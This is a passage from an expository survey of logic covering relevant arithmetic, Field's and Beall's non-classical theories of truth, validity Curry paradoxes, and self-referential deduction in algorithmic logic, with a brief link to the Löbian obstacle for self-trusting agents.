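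Even a proof of the first half alone would not give R# the reflection schema. In Peano arithmetic, "0 = 1 has no proof" is equivalent to Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. With a relevant conditional the equivalence fails, because a false antecedent does not make the conditional true. R# may be able to prove that 0 = 1 has no proof, but the finite models show that it cannot prove Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 for any provability predicate that satisfies necessitation. Some theorem of R# has a code number that differs from that of 0 = 1 by some m greater than 1. In the model modulo m, the two code numbers are equal. R# proves that the theorem is provable, so that statement counts as true in the model, and therefore so does Prov(0 = 1). But 0 = 1 counts as false there, so the conditional fails.

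### A theorem that R# misses

Meyer hoped that R# would contain all the →-free theorems of Peano arithmetic. It would if its theorems were closed under disjunctive syllogism, meaning that whenever A ∨ B and ¬A are theorems, B is too. R has this property, even though disjunctive syllogism is not one of its rules. But Friedman and Meyer proved in *Whither relevant arithmetic?* (1992) that R# does not.

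The argument uses the complex numbers. R# can prove each of its negation-free theorems without the axiom that 0 is not a successor. The remaining axioms hold in the complex numbers, where 0 is the successor of −1. Induction holds there too, because any set of complex numbers definable in the language of arithmetic either is finite or omits only finitely many numbers. If such a set contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, it also contains 1, 2, 3 and so on, so it is infinite and can omit only finitely many numbers. But if it omitted some z, it would also omit z − 1, z − 2 and so on, so it must contain every complex number.

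It remains to find a negation-free theorem of Peano arithmetic that is false of the complex numbers. Ferguson and Priest (2021), in *Meyer’s Relevant Arithmetic*, give the one that Friedman found:

For every x there is a y such that for every z there are a and b with a(2x + 1) + b(y − z²) = 1.

For whole numbers, this means that for every odd number 2x + 1 there is a y such that y − z² shares no prime factor with 2x + 1, whatever z is. Such a y exists because, for every odd prime, some numbers leave a remainder on division by that prime that no square leaves. In the complex numbers, however, x can be −1/2, which makes 2x + 1 zero. For any y, z can be a square root of y, which makes y − z² zero as well, so the equation becomes 0 = 1.

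The missing theorem shows that the assurance from finite models covers less than ordinary arithmetic, not that R# proves anything false. If a mathematician proves A ∨ B and ¬A in R# and then concludes B, B may not be a theorem of R#, in which case the assurance does not cover it. Slaney notes that the assurance does cover a classical proof as long as it contains no irrelevant steps.

Adding a rule with infinitely many premises to R# repairs the gap. In the resulting system, R##, one may conclude that all numbers have a property if 0, 1, 2, and so on have each been proved to have it. R## contains every →-free truth of arithmetic, is closed under disjunctive syllogism, and still has the finite models. But no finite reasoner can apply the rule, and Meyer's proof of closure is not constructive.

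### Work since 2021

Meyer's two typescripts circulated only in incomplete copies until 2021, when Ferguson and Priest published them in a special journal issue alongside new research. In *Relevant Arithmetic and Mathematical Pluralism*, from the same issue, Weber (2021) doubts that relevant arithmetic describes how mathematicians have reasoned. Weber suggests that it may be most acceptable as one legitimate arithmetic among several, though it might still guide future practice.

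Slaney's 2024 paper discusses the more basic problem that R# does not extend well to fractions. The fractions 4/6 and 2/3 are equal, so if 4/6 = 1, then 2/3 = 1. In whole numbers, this becomes the claim that 4 = 6 implies 2 = 3. R# cannot prove this claim, because 4 = 6 holds modulo 2 but 2 = 3 does not. Keeping R# unchanged means giving up either the usual behaviour of equality between fractions or the usual equivalence between a/b = c/d and ad = bc.

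Slaney's preferred remedy, R♮, adds the axiom 0 = x + 1 → 0 = 1. Every false equation then implies every other equation. R♮ can be extended to fractions, and it proves all the →-free theorems of Peano arithmetic, including the one that R# does not prove. But it also proves 0 = 2 → 0 = 1, which Meyer gave as an example of a conditional that a relevant logic should not accept.

R♮ also loses all the finite models except one with a single number. Every equation is true in that model, so the model cannot be used to show that 0 = 1 is unprovable. It can be used to show that R♮ is not trivial, because 0 ≠ 0 → 2 + 2 = 4 fails there. Some such loss was unavoidable, because finitary proofs that R♮ contains classical arithmetic and that it never proves 0 = 1 would together give a finitary proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

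Brady instead weakens the logic further. His arithmetic MC# uses a logic in which A → B means that the meaning of A contains the meaning of B. According to Ferguson and Priest, Brady's contribution to the 2021 issue shows that MC# can consistently represent general recursion, and so every computable function. Brady has also proved by finitary means that MC# is free of contradictions, which is the sixth and strongest item on Meyer's list. But MC# lacks excluded middle. Whenever it proves "A or B" about particular numbers, it proves A or it proves B, so it could have excluded middle only if it proved or refuted every such statement.

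## Theories that use modus ponens but cannot assert that it preserves truth

A reasoner that uses Brady's logic DK can apply detachment freely but cannot assert that detachment preserves truth. Field's *Saving Truth from Paradox* (2008) and Beall's *Spandrels of Truth* (2009) defend theories of truth with this feature. Both theories keep transparent truth, detachment and structural contraction, and give up conditional proof, the contraction law and pseudo modus ponens. Field drops excluded middle and accepts neither the Liar nor its negation, while Beall keeps excluded middle and accepts both.

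### Field's conditional

Field starts from a construction that Saul Kripke published in 1975. Sentences can be true, false or undecided, and at first every sentence of the form T(A) is undecided. At each later stage, T(A) takes the value that A had at the stage before. Eventually the values stop changing, so A and T(A) have the same value for every A. The Liar stays undecided.

Kripke's construction has no good conditional. "If A then B" can only mean "not-A or B", which is undecided when A and B are both undecided, so even "if the Liar is true, then the Liar is true" fails to be true. In *Field's Logic of Truth*, Vann McGee recalls Solomon Feferman's complaint that "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning" is possible in such a logic.

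Field adds a conditional by running a second process on top of Kripke's. *On artifacts and truth-preservation* (Standefer 2015) describes this second process in detail. At stage 0 every conditional is undecided, and Kripke's process assigns values to the other sentences on that basis. The values are ranked, with false lowest, undecided in the middle and true highest. At the next stage, A → B becomes true if A's value at the previous stage was no higher than B's, and false otherwise. Kripke's process then runs again. After infinitely many stages, the process reaches a limit stage, where a conditional keeps its value if that value had stopped changing and otherwise becomes undecided. The process continues through further stages and limits until it starts to repeat. Certain limit stages in the resulting cycle, which Field calls acceptable, give the sentences their final values.

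Let ⊥ be 0 = 1, and let K be a Curry sentence for ⊥, so that K is equivalent to K → ⊥:

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Limit stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, and also K → ⊥ | undecided | false | true | false | undecided |
| K → (K → ⊥) | undecided | true | true | true | true |
| (K ∧ (K → ⊥)) → ⊥ | undecided | false | true | false | undecided |

The first two rows show why the contraction law fails, and the last shows that pseudo modus ponens fails too. An argument is valid here if its conclusion is true at every acceptable stage where its premises are. K is never true at an acceptable stage, so ⊥ follows from K, but K → ⊥ is undecided, so conditional proof fails. Detachment is valid because when a conditional is true at an acceptable stage, its consequent has a value there at least as high as its antecedent's. In Brady's models, a conditional that fails at one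 stage never holds at a later one, but here it can, so K keeps changing value.

This conditional also lets a reasoner say what is wrong with the Liar, which is impossible in Kripke's theory. Field defines "A is determinately true" as A ∧ ¬(A → ¬A), and his theory implies that the Liar is not determinately true.

McGee admires the result but objects that Field gives no explicit list of rules. The only way to find out whether a principle is valid is to work through the models, and no system of proof could capture everything they validate. In a passage quoted in Welch's *On Field's "Saving Truth from Paradox"*, Field suggests that the genuine validities may be only part of what the models validate, chosen so that a mechanical procedure can generate it. A reasoner with finite proofs would have to work with such a part anyway. Leaving some things out may even be an improvement. For the sentence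 "This sentence is true", the models validate "if that sentence is true, then it is not true" merely because both halves are always undecided. Welch is also concerned that the existence of Field's main model requires stronger axioms about sets of numbers than any other piece of ordinary mathematics.

### Beall's conditional

Beall's models contain possible and impossible worlds. "And" and "or" work normally at all of them. At a possible world, A → B is true if B is true at every world, possible or impossible, where A is true. At an impossible world x, A → B is true if, for every pair of worlds (y, z) that the model relates x to, B is true at z whenever A is true at y. Since x need not be related to the pair (x, x), A and A → B can both be true at x when B is not.

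Validity concerns only possible worlds. If A → B is true at a possible world, then B is true at every world where A is, including that one, so detachment is valid. For the same reason, ⊥ follows from K. But K can be true at an impossible world where ⊥ is not. K → ⊥ is also true at that world, so that world is a counterexample to both K → ⊥ and (K ∧ (K → ⊥)) → ⊥.

Both constructions show that a theory can do without conditional proof. They explain less well why someone who has derived ⊥ from K should not conclude "if K, then ⊥". Field answers that K's value never stabilizes. Beall answers that detachment fails at some worlds, which comes close to restating the problem.

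### Where the endorsement of detachment stops

A reasoner with transparent truth can come within one step of asserting that detachment preserves truth:

1. A, A → B ⊢ B (detachment)
2. T(A), T(A → B) ⊢ T(B) (from 1, by transparency)
3. T(A) ∧ T(A → B) ⊢ T(B) (from 2, by the rules for ordinary conjunction)
4. ⊢ (T(A) ∧ T(A → B)) → T(B) (from 3, by conditional proof)

Field and Beall accept lines 1 to 3. They have to reject line 4 because transparency turns it into pseudo modus ponens, from which every sentence follows by Meyer, Routley and Dunn's derivation.

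The reasoner can infer that B is true from the truth of A and A → B, but it cannot assert the general claim that, for all A and B, if A and A → B are true, then B is true. Field grants that a theory without modus ponens would have an advantage, since conditional proof would let it assert that valid arguments preserve truth.

For K and ⊥, the sentence on line 4 is equivalent to K. Field accepts neither this sentence nor its negation. Beall accepts the negation. By excluded middle, either K or not-K. K leads to ⊥, which implies everything, including not-K, so not-K follows in both cases. Beall is therefore committed to saying that detachment sometimes fails to preserve truth. Murzi and Shapiro point out that this does not commit him to a valid argument with true premises and a false conclusion.

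Standefer argues that Field's theory implies that at least one of its own rules does not preserve truth. Field thought that the theory never implies this and only fails, in some cases, to imply that a rule preserves truth, which he considered a virtue. The Liar sentence, L, provides an example. In Field's logic a contradiction implies everything, so the argument from L ∧ ¬L to ⊥ is valid. But L ∧ ¬L is undecided at every stage and ⊥ is false, so (L ∧ ¬L) → ⊥ is false at every stage after the first. The theory therefore implies that it is not the case that if L ∧ ¬L is true, then ⊥ is true. According to Standefer, one can adjust the theory to avoid such results, but then more arguments are valid only because of how the construction works.

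### The endorsements that remain

Such a reasoner can still say a good deal in favour of detachment:

- After asserting A and A → B, it can assert T(B).
- For all A and B, it can assert T(A → B) → (T(A) → T(B)), which transparency reduces to (A → B) → (A → B).
- After proving A → B, it can assert (T(A) ∧ T(A → B)) → T(B), because A ∧ (A → B) implies A, and A implies B.

The last of these covers every use of modus ponens in a proof from the axioms, so once the reasoner has taken a step, it can assert that the step preserved truth. Similarly, Peano arithmetic proves instances of the reflection schema only for sentences that it can prove. To assert in advance that its steps will preserve truth, the reasoner would have to know that every conditional it can prove is true, which again amounts to reflection.

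The nested conditional in the second item seems to endorse detachment fully. In Field's models it holds as a general law about all sentences, and those models can use the ordinary numbers, whereas the same law made Łukasiewicz arithmetic inconsistent. But the reasoner cannot merge the two antecedents into "if A → B and A are both true", since this would give pseudo modus ponens. It also cannot endorse all its other rules in nested form. For example, the rule that A and ¬A imply anything would become T(A) → (T(¬A) → T(⊥)), which is false in Field's models when A is the Liar.

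In *What is Logical Validity?*, Field also holds that no valid argument is a clear case of failure to preserve truth, and that one should be at least as confident that a valid argument preserves truth as that its premises are all true. He keeps the full principle that valid sentences, which need no premises, are true.

Unlike Field, Beall can assert "either A is not true, or B is true" whenever B follows from A. By excluded middle, either A holds or not-A does. In the first case B follows, and in the second A is not true. This is truth preservation with "if" read as "not-A or B", and Beall says in *Non-detachable Validity and Deflationism* that he accepts truth preservation only in this sense. But his logic is paraconsistent, so it does not allow the inference from "not-A or B" and A to B. He can therefore assert this form of truth preservation for all his rules but cannot use it to get from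 true premises to a true conclusion.

### Does the position undermine itself?

Most logicians would say that people may rely on modus ponens because it never leads from truths to untruths. A reasoner who follows Field or Beall relies on it just as heavily but cannot give this reason. Field complains that restricting structural contraction is radical, and Murzi and Shapiro reply that giving up truth preservation is a radical move.

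Field's first defence is that validity should not be defined as truth preservation. Someone who takes his approach rejects K because they can reason from it to 0 = 1. If "valid" meant "truth-preserving", calling this reasoning valid would amount to asserting T(K) → T(0 = 1), which is equivalent to K. So they could not call the reasoning valid without asserting the sentence they reject. But the argument assumes that 0 = 1 follows from K. In affine logic it follows only from K used twice, and the fused form of truth preservation holds. Field therefore shows only that his own theory needs a different account of validity.

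His second example does not depend on his theory. Some philosophers hold that the Liar is not true, and that the claim "the Liar is not true" is not true either. They therefore reject the step from "the Liar is not true" to "it is true that the Liar is not true". But they accept every sentence of the form T(A) → T(T(A)), so the definition would make this step valid. For these philosophers, truth preservation does not even guarantee good reasoning. The example does not count against theories with transparent truth, in which asserting a sentence is equivalent to asserting that it is true.

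*What is Logical Validity?* explains validity by its role in regulating belief rather than by the definition. To regard an argument as valid is, in large part, to accept that one should not fully believe its premises without fully believing its conclusion. For partial belief, doubt about the conclusion should not exceed the sum of the doubts about the premises. Someone who believes A and A → B to degree 0.9 each has a doubt of 0.1 about each, so they should believe B to at least degree 0.8. K also deserves belief to degree 0, because 0 = 1 follows from it and deserves degree 0. The claim that detachment preserves truth in the case of K and ⊥ is equivalent to K, so it deserves degree 0 as well. A reasoner that follows this rule therefore firmly rejects the claim while continuing to use detachment.

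On this account, detachment has a definite role that does not depend on the truth-preservation principle. The account does not explain why this constraint on belief is better than others. Field can give the obvious answer, that obeying it leads from true beliefs to true beliefs, only in the cases where he accepts truth preservation. He leaves "valid" undefined and compares it to "not" and "and", which people also understand by learning how to use them.

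Field's other defence appeals to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which prevents a consistent theory like his from proving by induction that all its theorems are true. Field argues that the induction fails at the claim that the theory's rules preserve truth. It needs the conditional "if everything with a proof of n lines is true, then everything with a proof of n + 1 lines is true". A reasoner using his theory can infer the second half from the first, but would need conditional proof to assert the conditional.

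Gödel's theorem gives a reason not to expect a single general claim about all the rules, but it does not explain why individual instances of (A ∧ (A → B)) → B are missing. Peano arithmetic is also subject to the theorem, yet it proves every instance in its language. Field's reasoner lacks some instances because it combines transparent truth with structural contraction and detachment.

In a related comparison, McGee points out that a classical mathematician can prove, by induction on the length of proofs, every sentence of the form "if pure logic proves A, then A", even when A contains the word "true". Field replies that no consistent theory with basic arithmetic and finitely many axioms can prove all of these sentences. Let C be the conjunction of the theory's axioms. If the theory proved "if pure logic proves ¬C, then ¬C", it could also prove that pure logic does not prove ¬C, and so that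 its axioms are consistent. Field adds that a wide range of theories with infinitely many axioms can be extended to theories with finitely many, without adding theorems in the original language. McGee answers that the extended theories have only a restricted form of induction, and that mathematicians who keep the full form can still prove every instance.

A classical reasoner can therefore endorse its logic, though not its whole theory. McGee admits that a proof of one's own soundness usually counts for little, because unsound theories can produce one too. He thinks the classical proof matters because Field is trying to persuade people who already trust classical logic to give it up.

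Beall replies by accepting that validity does not "detach". In his view, there is no valid argument from "the argument from A to B is valid" and "A is true" to "B is true". This makes little difference when the reasoner has the argument in front of it, since it can go through the steps. It matters more when the reasoner knows only that some argument is valid and has true premises, perhaps because a reliable colleague said so, and wants to infer that the argument's conclusion is true. The Löbian obstacle also arises only for proofs the agent has not seen.

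For those who insist that validity must detach, Beall suggests a hierarchy of validity relations, in which one can state at each level that the relation below it preserves truth. This resembles the tower of theories in which each theory proves reflection for those beneath it but none proves it for itself. Beall does not propose such levels for truth, because people need a single truth predicate to generalize about all the sentences of their language.

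### Murzi and Shapiro's defence of truth preservation

Murzi and Shapiro reject the assumption that transparent truth rules out truth preservation. They observe that the argument against truth preservation needs a single kind of "and" with two properties. It must combine the premises of modus ponens so that B follows from "A and (A → B)", and A must imply "A and A". Without structural contraction, ordinary conjunction lacks the first property and fusion lacks the second.

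Zardini takes fusion, rather than ordinary conjunction, to be the "and" of ordinary speech, because he thinks the job of "and" is to combine premises. But Murzi and Shapiro point to logics, such as the relevant logic without contraction (RW), in which premises combine in two ways. In the first, how many times a premise is used matters, and in the second it does not. Detachment combines its premises in the first way, and other arguments combine theirs in the second. Each valid argument then has its own truth-preservation principle, stated with fusion or ordinary conjunction depending on how its premises combine. Such logics also keep the familiar inference from "A and (B or C)" to "(A and B) or (A and C)", which fails for ordinary conjunction in affine logic.

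Field and Beall can consistently refuse this option, since they keep structural contraction. The two sides differ less over detachment than the debate suggests. In a logic with fusion, the fused principle is equivalent to T(A → B) → (T(A) → T(B)), which Field's reasoner also asserts. Field thinks it obvious that this nested sentence cannot support the inductive proof that all theorems are true. The two sides disagree more over arguments that use a premise twice. Field's reasoner considers the argument from K to ⊥ valid but cannot say that it preserves truth. A contraction-free reasoner accepts only the argument from two uses of K to ⊥, and it can say that this argument preserves truth.

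Neither side can prove that all its theorems are true. Murzi and Shapiro argue that the induction fails because the ordinary "all" requires the premises of modus ponens to be joined by ordinary conjunction. They also considered Zardini's "all", which extends fusion. A theory with this "all" would have escaped Gödel's theorem because of its infinite rules, but it has since turned out to be trivial.

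### Keeping conditional proof and giving up transparency

Stern (2024), in *Adequate conditionals and Kripke's theory of truth*, considers a conditional adequate only if it obeys both detachment and conditional proof. Given the usual structural rules, Curry's paradox prevents a theory from having both an adequate conditional and transparent truth. Stern observes that most authors, including Field and Beall, have kept transparent truth, but he keeps the adequate conditional.

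Stern's construction assigns the values true, false and undecided, as Kripke's does, but the value of a conditional depends on many assignments at once. A → B is true on an assignment if B is true on every admissible assignment that extends it and makes A true. An extension may settle undecided sentences but may not change the values of the others. Stern shows that some assignments give A and T(A) the same value for every sentence A. Other admissible assignments give them different values for some A, so A and T(A) cannot always replace each other inside conditionals.

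A reasoner with this conditional can assert the contraction law and pseudo modus ponens, which says that detachment works, but it cannot assert for every A that A holds if it is true, T(A) → A. Let K be the sentence T(K) → ⊥. Then T(K) → K is T(K) → (T(K) → ⊥), and the contraction law gives T(K) → ⊥, which is K. On an assignment where K and T(K) have the same value, T(K) would also be true, and ⊥ would follow.

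In *Conditionals in Theories of Truth*, Gupta and Standefer use two conditionals with different logics, one for the rule from A to T(A) and another for the rule from T(A) to A.

### Grounded arithmetic

The computer scientist Bryan Ford restricts conditional proof differently, by requiring the reasoner to show first that the supposition has a truth value. His grounded arithmetic (GA), a system for reasoning about programs, places no restrictions on self-referential definitions. Defining bad(x) as bad(x) + 1 would lead to 0 = 1 in an ordinary theory, but it is harmless in GA because a computation that never ends has no value.

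Srikanth and Ford (2026), in *Formalizing Paradoxes in Grounded Arithmetic using Isabelle/HOL*, call the requirement *habeas quid*, roughly "have a thing before you use it". It applies to the rules for proof by contradiction, implication and "all". In a proof by contradiction, for example, a reasoner that derives both C and ¬C from A can conclude ¬A only if it has already shown that A is either true or false.

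GA lets someone define K directly as K → P. Before supposing K in a conditional proof, the reasoner must show that K has a truth value. To do that, it must show that K → P has one, which requires a value for K unless P is true. This requirement is circular, so the reasoner cannot suppose K and derive P. Modus ponens needs no restriction, because B is true whenever A and A → B are.

Srikanth and Ford count steps of computation to prove that the Curry sentence K has no value. If P is false and K had a value after some number of steps, then K → P would have one after fewer steps, and K would have one after no more steps than K → P. Repeating the argument leads down to 0 steps, when nothing has a value. They did this proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant with classical logic, and not in GA.

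The strongest results about the system's reliability also come from outside it. Srikanth and Ford report that in Basic GA, the quantifier-free part, every rule preserves truth and every true formula has a proof. They describe these as metalogical properties, meaning theorems about Basic GA. GA can also reason about its own computations, but the *habeas quid* requirement limits what it can prove about its own rules. To prove (A ∧ (A → B)) → B by conditional proof, a reasoner must first show that A ∧ (A → B) has a truth value. It can therefore endorse modus ponens for sentences whose values it can establish, including all ordinary calculations that terminate, but not for K.

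Similarly, Basic GA does not prove every instance of the reflection schema Prov(A) → A if Prov(A) is a program that searches for a proof of A and stops when it finds one. Basic GA is consistent, so the search for a proof of 0 = 1 never ends, and Prov(0 = 1) has no value. A conditional has no value if its antecedent has none and its consequent is false, so Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 has no value either. Basic GA proves only truths, so it does not prove this conditional.

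## A theory that speaks of its own validity

Field and Beall allow B to follow from A in cases where they refuse to assert A → B. They can defend this by saying that "if" does not mean "follows from". The defence is not available for a predicate that has exactly this meaning. Let Val(A, B) mean "B follows from A by my own rules". Two principles seem to belong to that meaning:

1. Validity proof: if B follows from A, the theory may assert Val(A, B).
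2. Validity detachment: B follows from A together with Val(A, B).

When A is a trivial truth ⊤, Val(⊤, B) amounts to "B is provable". Validity proof then becomes necessitation, and validity detachment becomes the inference from "B is provable" to B. The two principles therefore generalize the ones behind the Knower paradox.

"My own rules" include more than the rules of logic. Peano arithmetic can endorse pure logic without paradox, because validity proof then covers only derivations that use logic alone. *The Inexpressibility of Validity* (Murzi 2013) concerns a wider notion that also counts "Leslie is a brother, so Leslie is male" as valid. People rely on such arguments as readily as on purely logical ones, so the wider notion is the one that guides their reasoning.

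### Curry's argument without a conditional

Let V be a sentence equivalent to Val(V, P), so that V amounts to "P follows from this sentence". The validity Curry paradox derives P in seven steps:

1. V ⊢ V (everything follows from itself)
2. V ⊢ Val(V, P) (from 1 and the choice of V)
3. V, V ⊢ P (from 1 and 2, by validity detachment, using V once as the premise and once to obtain Val(V, P))
4. V ⊢ P (from 3, by structural contraction)
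5. ⊢ Val(V, P) (from 4, by validity proof)
6. ⊢ V (from 5 and the choice of V)
7. ⊢ P (from 5 and 6, by validity detachment)

Without structural contraction, the derivation stops at line 3. Murzi and Rossi (2017), in *Naïve validity*, also consider a stronger form of validity proof that allows additional premises. Applying it to line 3 gives only V ⊢ Val(V, P), which is line 2 again. A theory without cut blocks the argument at line 7 instead.

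Murzi traces the first known version of the argument to Jean de Celaya, a sixteenth-century author. Beall and Murzi discuss a similar argument linked to the medieval author known as Pseudo-Scotus: "This argument is valid. Therefore, 1 + 1 = 3." The usual proof that the Pseudo-Scotus argument is valid assumes that valid arguments preserve truth, which Field and Beall deny. The seven steps above do not rely on this assumption.

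### The case for dropping contraction

Weakening the conditional has no effect on this paradox, because the derivation does not use one. Line 5 instead uses validity proof, the counterpart of conditional proof. Beall and Murzi argue that validity proof is much harder to give up than conditional proof. If B follows from A and the theory cannot assert Val(A, B), then Val does not express what follows from what in that theory. They admit they have no decisive argument for validity detachment, but they think a validity predicate needs it just as much.

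The paradox requires a two-place predicate. With a one-place predicate for valid sentences, the corresponding sentence would be "if this sentence is valid, then P", which contains a conditional. Field points out that a theory without conditional proof can block that version the same way it blocks the ordinary Curry paradox.

Beall and Murzi consider several ways to keep structural contraction. A theory could lack a predicate for its own validity, but people talk about validity, and a theory of their language should account for that. It could have a single truth predicate and a hierarchy of validity predicates. Bruno Whittle objected in 2004 that avoiding hierarchies was supposed to be the main advantage of such theories of truth. Or it could reject one of the two principles about validity while keeping transparent truth. Beall and Murzi find this awkward because the two paradoxes have the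 same structure, which suggests they should have the same solution. They think the most natural common solution for logicians who already reject the contraction law for conditionals is to reject structural contraction as well.

Beall and Murzi do not claim to have defended that solution, and they raise two difficulties for it. The first is that someone who supposes A seems to be reasoning about a situation in which A is true, and it should not matter how often they use A. Treating premises as resources answers this objection, but premises are presumably resources for constructing proofs, so validity would have to be a matter of proof rather than of truth in situations. The second difficulty is that good mathematics also uses contraction. Beall and Murzi cite Slaney's remark that it plays a part in both Russell's paradox and Cantor's theorem, which states that every set has more subsets than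 members. A logician who wants to keep the theorem must explain why contraction is safe there but not in the paradox.

### Field's reply

Field denies that any single notion of validity obeys both validity proof and validity detachment. Beall and Murzi had supported the two principles with the schema "the theory proves Val(A, B) exactly when B follows from A". One half of this schema is validity proof. The other half, that B follows from A if the theory proves Val(A, B), is weaker than validity detachment, which also applies when a reasoner merely supposes Val(A, B), as in line 3. Peano arithmetic satisfies the weaker principle for Prov but, by Löb's theorem, not the stronger one.

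Field then considers what Val might mean. Suppose that Val(A, B) means that B is provable from A in a theory T. There are two cases:

- If T is also the theory one reasons in, validity proof holds, because T can check its own derivations. Validity detachment would give T reflection for its own proofs, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if T is classical and consistent.
- If one reasons in a stronger theory that proves T sound, validity detachment holds but validity proof fails, because the stronger theory can derive conclusions that T cannot.

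Other definitions also fail to satisfy both principles. If validity is necessary preservation of truth, the paradox is a paradox about truth, and those who reject conditional proof will reject validity proof for the same reason. Field also describes a hierarchy of validity predicates, like the one Beall suggested. When B follows from A at level n, level n + 1 proves Valₙ(A, B). Level n + 1 also allows the inference from A and Valₙ(A, B) to B. Both principles hold in this form, but moving up a level each time blocks the derivation.

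Field gives a shorter argument that does not use validity proof. Lines 1 to 4 establish that P follows from V. If Val(V, P) simply means that P follows from V, then Val(V, P) is true, and so V is true. When P is an absurdity, V is a true sentence from which an absurdity follows. Field concludes that someone who keeps structural contraction and reads Val this way should blame validity detachment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Shapiro with the same reasoning and considers it arguably more powerful than the original paradox. The argument is also a problem for theories without cut, since they accept line 4.

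### Whether validity is provability

Murzi proves a counterpart of Tarski's theorem about truth: no non-trivial theory with basic arithmetic and the standard structural rules can define its own consequence relation. Defining it would give the theory both principles, and the seven steps would follow. Murzi accepts that Löb's theorem excludes validity detachment if validity is provability in a theory whose theorems a program can list. But Murzi denies that validity is provability of this kind, for three reasons:

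- Some arguments with infinitely many premises seem valid, such as the argument from "0 has property F", "1 has property F" and so on to "every number has property F".
- Some arithmetical truth might have no proof of any kind. It would then count as invalid while provable truths of the same sort counted as valid, which seems arbitrary.
- It is a truism that valid sentences are true, and a theory that equates validity with its own provability cannot assert this. One might accept that loss in order to escape the paradox, but one cannot assume it in order to show that there is no paradox.

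Field had also argued in *Saving Truth from Paradox* that validity should obey excluded middle, partly because a guide to reasoning should classify every argument as valid or not valid. Murzi replies that a similar argument would make truth classical, since truth guides assertion, and Field does not accept that conclusion.

Murzi's answer shows that there may be a notion of validity that no formal system fully captures. Such a notion does not help a reasoner whose proofs a program can check. For that reasoner, "B follows from A by my own rules" is a claim about finite derivations, and Field's first case applies to it.

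Dropping structural contraction may not help that reasoner either. In Ghosh's Contraction Free Arithmetic, the statement "some number codes a derivation of B from A" contracts, just as Prov(A) does. If Val(A, B) means this and the arithmetic can construct V, then line 4 follows from line 3 without any structural rule, and the two principles make the theory trivial.

A validity predicate that does not describe derivations can obey both principles. In the affine theory of truth, let Val(A, B) be T(A) → T(B), which is a conditional applied to names of sentences. Validity proof holds by conditional proof, validity detachment holds by detachment, and the theory is not trivial. But this predicate does not fit the ordinary meaning of "follows", because if snow is white, the theory counts "snow is white" as following from "grass is green". Field uses this example against a strengthened form of Beall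 and Murzi's schema.

Murzi and Rossi answer Field's challenge with grounded validity, a notion modelled on Kripke's theory of truth and taken from a construction by Carlo Nicolai and Rossi. The construction starts with arguments whose conclusion is a basic truth of arithmetic or whose premise is a basic falsehood. It then adds more by the classical rules, and after adding the argument from A to B it also accepts Val(A, B). Contraction, cut and validity proof all hold. The derivation fails at line 1, because the argument from V to itself never traces back to arithmetic. Validity detachment holds only as a rule for combining results: if Val(A, B) follows from X and A follows from Y, then B follows from X and Y together.

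Murzi and Rossi claim only that grounded validity is a coherent notion, not that we should give up the principle that everything follows from itself. The construction supports their claim, but it too accepts every argument whose conclusion is a basic arithmetical truth, whatever the premises. Grounded validity therefore behaves more like a conditional than like what a reasoner can derive, so the construction only partly answers Field.

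### A program that computes its own consequences

*Stability and Paradox in Algorithmic Logic* (Aitken and Barrett, 2005) studies a system in which "B follows from A" is a statement about a program anyone could run. Every statement in the system has the form "this algorithm, given this input, halts with this output." A rule of inference is also an algorithm, which takes a list of statements and returns the list with new conclusions added. A library is a sequence of such rules.

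The program DEDUCE takes a list of hypotheses, a library and a target statement. It applies the library's rules repeatedly, halting with output 1 if the target appears on the list and running forever otherwise. The statement A ⇒ B means that DEDUCE halts with output 1 given hypothesis A and target B. It serves as Val(A, B) for that library. Prove(A) stands for ⊤ ⇒ A, and ¬A stands for A ⇒ ⊥, where ⊥ is a plainly false statement, such as that a copying program turns 0 into 1.

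One rule of the system adds true statements to the list by running algorithms and recording their outputs. A library with this rule proves every true statement of the system, because running an algorithm that halts confirms its output. Validity proof follows because if the library can deduce B from A, then A ⇒ B is true, so the library proves it.

Aitken and Barrett call a library valid if its rules never lead from true statements to a false one. When a library is valid and both A and A ⇒ B are true, B is true as well. It would therefore seem safe to add the rule "from A and A ⇒ B, infer B" to the library. To show that it is not, they construct a program called Curry. Let Q be the statement that Curry outputs 1 when it runs on its own code and the library. Curry outputs 1 exactly when DEDUCE can get from Q to ⊥, so Q is true exactly when Q ⇒ ⊥ is true. A harmless rule lets the library infer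 either of these statements from the other. With the new rule added, the following happens:

1. DEDUCE starts with Q on its list.
2. The harmless rule adds Q ⇒ ⊥.
3. The new rule adds ⊥, from Q and Q ⇒ ⊥.
4. DEDUCE has now reached ⊥ from Q, so Q ⇒ ⊥ is true, and therefore Q is true.
5. The library has led from a true statement to a false one, so it is not valid.

Steps 2 and 3 both use Q. DEDUCE allows this because statements stay on the list after a rule has used them, which amounts to structural contraction.

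The new rule is reliable for any valid library that does not contain it. But adding it changes what the library can deduce, and so which statements of the form A ⇒ B are true. Aitken and Barrett therefore look for a stable base, a set of rules such that any library containing them is valid as long as its other rules are valid. They find one with eleven rules and show that fourteen familiar rules cannot belong to any stable base. Six of the fourteen are listed here.

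| Excluded rule | Why it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| From A and A ⇒ B, infer B | It leads from Q to ⊥, as shown above. |
| From Prove(A), infer A | From A and A ⇒ B a library can deduce Prove(B), so this rule would yield B. |
| From A ∨ B, A ⇒ C and B ⇒ C, infer C | When A and B are the same statement, it does the work of the first rule. |
| From A ∨ B and ¬A, infer B | From Q and ¬Q it yields ⊥, by way of Q ∨ ⊥. |
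| Assert A ∨ ¬A | If the library is valid, Q and ¬Q are both false. |
| From A, infer ¬¬A | When A is ⊤, the conclusion is the library's statement of its own consistency. |

The last entry is a version of Gödel's second theorem. ¬¬⊤ means that the library can deduce ⊥ from Prove(⊥). The library can deduce Prove(⊥) from Q and ¬Q, so it could deduce ⊥ if it also had this consistency statement. Even the rule for deducing Prove(A) from Prove(Prove(A)) is unsafe.

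A library can safely contain a more cautious rule for arguing by cases. Before using A ⇒ C and B ⇒ C, this rule runs DEDUCE for a limited time to confirm that both are true. Each deduction it confirms takes fewer steps than the deduction that relies on it. If the rule led from a true statement to a false one, the shortest deduction that did so would have to rely on a shorter one that also did so, which is impossible. The parent agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's problem can likewise rely on any proof it has checked.

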